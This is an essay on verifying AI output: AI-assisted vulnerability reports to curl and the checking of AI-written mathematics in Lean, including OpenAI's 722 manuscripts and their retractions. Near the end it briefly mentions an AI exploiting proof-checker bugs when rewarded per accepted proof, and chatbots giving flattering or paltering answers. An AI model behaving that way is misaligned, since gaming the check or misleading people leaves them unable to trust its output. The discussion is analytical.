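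Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly, so that volunteers outside the team can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this won't reduce the work per report and will give attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. The team had considered dismissing all minor vulnerabilities, but if curl declines to list a real one in the shared international catalogue, the finder can appeal and have someone else list it.

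### Why the reports improved

The most obvious explanation is that curl stopped paying for reports, which removed the reward for sending in a guess. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that stopping the bounty might not make much difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he said the flood had "dried out substantially", but thought the move to GitHub could be part of the reason. When curl went back to HackerOne, the volume returned without the invented reports. This suggests that the website mattered little, but leaves open how much the money mattered.

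Other projects' experience gives reason to doubt that money was the main cause. A maintainer whose project had never paid for reports told Stenberg that its bad reports had increased by 600%. In April, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him that they too were getting more and better reports. This was an informal poll, but curl's decision to stop paying is very unlikely to have improved the reports sent to Firefox.

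Better AI systems would explain why so many projects noticed the change at about the same time. But Stenberg seldom knew which model a sender had used, so he couldn't compare reports from old and new models.

The skill of the people using AI also mattered, even before the improvement. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, but for much of that period other people were using AI to send in nonsense. Skilled users could still misjudge how dangerous a flaw was. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, finished a week's study of curl and listed 22 issues. A week later the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026.

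Reports also now often include a *reproducer*, a small program or set of steps that triggers the flaw. Making one used to be one of the hardest parts of the work, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". A sender who runs the reproducer first will catch many false claims before anyone at curl has to read them. But the fake HTTP/3 report also came with a demonstration, so a reproducer is useful only if someone runs it.

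These causes overlap too much to measure separately. Better AI systems made reproducers easier to write, and reproducers let less skilled people filter out their own mistakes. Better AI is the most likely main cause, given the timing and the experience of other projects. The end of payments may also have discouraged some of the people who would still have submitted guesses.

### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

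A reproducer can show that a program crashes, but someone still has to decide whether the crash is dangerous. Mathematicians can use a stricter check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

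The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a plus or minus sign was wrong in one, and that the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI had warned that results without a computer-checkable proof might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

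Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the programming language and proof checker Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Five weeks after the release, the post counted only three retractions, all among the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. That is under 1% of those manuscripts, but the share with mistakes may be higher, since most of the write-ups are very hard to read and few people can have studied them closely.

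To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the *kernel* then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and results it has already accepted. The kernel would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that other programs can check the same proof independently.

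The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. If a dishonest author submits a false proof, the kernel rejects it and the reader loses only the time it took to run the check. The withdrawals therefore gave readers a reason to be more careful with the manuscripts that had no Lean code, but very little reason to doubt the proofs that Lean had accepted, even though the same model had written both.

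Mathematicians could rely on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, without trusting the company or following the argument. Many were angry with OpenAI over how it had obtained the result and whom it had credited, and they found most of the written proof incomprehensible. But according to Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, there seems to be little doubt that the result is correct, because it came with a proof in Lean.

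Mathematicians needed a check like this before AI, because nobody can personally verify every result they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". AI is now reducing the work of checking mathematics as well as writing it, by making the check easier to set up. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers.

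### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to check that this is the statement they care about. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A short, natural-looking version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

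People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A misstatement that is true but too weak is harder to notice. Suppose the code covered only exponents divisible by four, a case that Fermat could prove. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who checked only that Lean had accepted it might think it covered the whole theorem.

Something similar can happen with OpenAI's release. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, so this was not deception. But anyone who assumed that Lean had verified the main result of every theorem that came with code would have been wrong in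 about 13% of cases.

Comparing the statements is often much less work than checking the proofs. In August, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in a 249-page document (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Someone who trusts Lean can read the formal statements and skip most of those pages. In some fields, though, the statement is long. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. If AI wrote those definitions, a person has to check them too.

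Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, to look at a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had written in 13 million lines of Lean. His computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen the code run, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

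The checker can have faults too. Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, and Xena notes the worry that an AI system could exploit such a bug. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof could encourage this. Checking the proof with a second, independently written program would help, unless both programs had the same fault.

A correct proof may also be of little use. In February, an AI company produced Lean proofs of results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already working on. Avigad and colleagues report that the team found it easier to throw the AI's code away and write its own, with help from AI, than to clean it up. Nobody seriously doubted the results, but the mathematicians wanted code they could understand and build on, which verification did not provide.

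### Advice with no cheap check

Most advice people get from chatbots has no equivalent of a reproducer or a proof checker. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about back surgery can't find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and a good recovery doesn't prove the advice was right. Asking a second AI system may catch some errors, but not a flattering answer that both systems have learned to give.

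Parts of an answer are often easy to check. The patient can find out whether a medical trial exists and what it reported, but that gives little protection against paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements.

Even at curl and in mathematics, many of the remaining mistakes were in parts that no machine could check. Experts could find them because they knew what curl's users do and what the mathematicians meant to prove. A patient usually asks about surgery because they lack that kind of knowledge, so they still depend on the honesty of whoever answers.
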